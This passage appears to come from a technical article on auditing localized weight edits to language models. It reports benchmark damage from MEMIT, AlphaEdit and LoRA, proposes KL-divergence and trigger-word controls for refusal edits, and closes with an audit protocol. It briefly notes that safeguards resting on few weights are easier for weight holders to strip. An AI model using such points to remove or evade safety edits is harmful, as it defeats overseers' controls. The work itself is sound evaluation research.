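Anand found a similar blind spot in how models judge evidence. After 1,000 edits to facts, the test gave the model a question about an unedited fact and a passage that could contradict what it remembered:

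margin = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A margin far from zero means the model strongly prefers one answer. A cautious system can use the margin to answer only when the model is confident. The "average error" below is the error rate averaged over all levels of caution, from answering only the most confident cases to answering everything. Retrieval accuracy comes from a separate test in which the model received correct, outdated and misleading documents together.

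| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Rise in average error (points) | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.8 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| random noise | 62.5 | 9.9 | 0.5 | not reported |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.8 | 29.0 | 10.7 | 47.1 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 45.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 30.7 | 16.4 | 2.9 |

LoRA didn't change the model's MMLU score, but it made the model much worse at deciding which document to believe. General damage doesn't explain this well, because random noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37.3 percent raised the average error by only 8.8 points, less than MEMIT did. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly with MEMIT but tripled with LoRA, so checking it would have revealed the problem with LoRA.

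The usual editing metrics were even worse at detecting lost ability. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance accuracy on MMLU, but edit success stayed at 100 percent and the locality score looked normal.

### Better checks

One improvement is to compare the full output distribution instead of just the top answer. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the edited ones q:

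KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an edit changes them to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The top answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.38. On unrelated CounterFact prompts, Jeong and colleagues measured a divergence of 13.9 at the answer after ROME edits, 4.8 after AlphaEdit and 1.1 after KLOD. KL divergence covers only the tested prompts and doesn't show whether a change is harmful, so someone has to read the answers where the divergence is large.

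Another check is whether the model can still produce the edit's target tokens where they are correct. Hakimi and colleagues edited OLMo-7B to stop it from reproducing passages of its training text. Their method lowers the probability of particular tokens, so they tested it on other contexts that call for those tokens. The edit made at most five changes to output vectors per passage and damaged 19.3 percent of these controls, although scores on general tasks moved by less than 0.4 points. Another method, REVS, made about 376 changes per passage and damaged only 4.1 percent. Hakimi and colleagues' method did more damage partly because each of its changes can be much larger.

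Refusal edits need similar controls. If the trained refusal begins with "I'm sorry", an auditor could ask the model to draft an apology to a customer. If the edit uses the word "bomb", the auditor could ask history questions about bombs. For moral judgments, the controls should include unrelated scenarios whose correct answer is the label that the edit made less likely.

Auditors also need to repeat the tests as edits accumulate. After 50 of Hakimi and colleagues' edits, perplexity had risen by 1.3 from 16.6, and no task had lost more than 2.2 points. After 100, perplexity had risen by an average of 52.9, and two tasks had lost about 15 points each. The same 100 edits raised perplexity by between 1.5 and 107.7 depending on their order, so one successful run is weak evidence that a series of edits is safe.

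### A protocol for auditing a localized edit

Anyone with access to a model's weights can generally remove a safeguard more easily if it depends on only a few of them, so an audit should first establish who will have access. The protocol below is the author's synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard.

1. **Define the scope.** Before editing, list the answers that should change and similar ones that should not. Record who will be able to download or retrain the model.
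2. **Train comparison models.** Use the same data for full fine-tuning, well-tuned LoRA and an edit to an equal number of random weights.
3. **Measure ability.** Run the same knowledge, reasoning and open-ended tests on every model, including the unedited one. Add perplexity, and count refusals separately from other errors.
4. **Measure needless refusals.** Use borderline prompts such as XSTest, plus harmless requests from a source that played no part in finding or training the weights.
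5. **Look for hidden changes.** Measure KL divergence on unrelated prompts and on controls that share the edit's trigger words or target tokens. Read the answers that changed most.
6. **Test other dispositions.** Use free-text questions about honesty, moral judgment and conflicting evidence, even if the edit only concerns refusals. For questions with fixed labels, report accuracy for each label.
7. **Repeat the audit.** Run it after every batch of edits and after any further training, and try several orders when edits accumulate. Set limits in advance for acceptable damage, and keep the original weights so that the edit can be undone.
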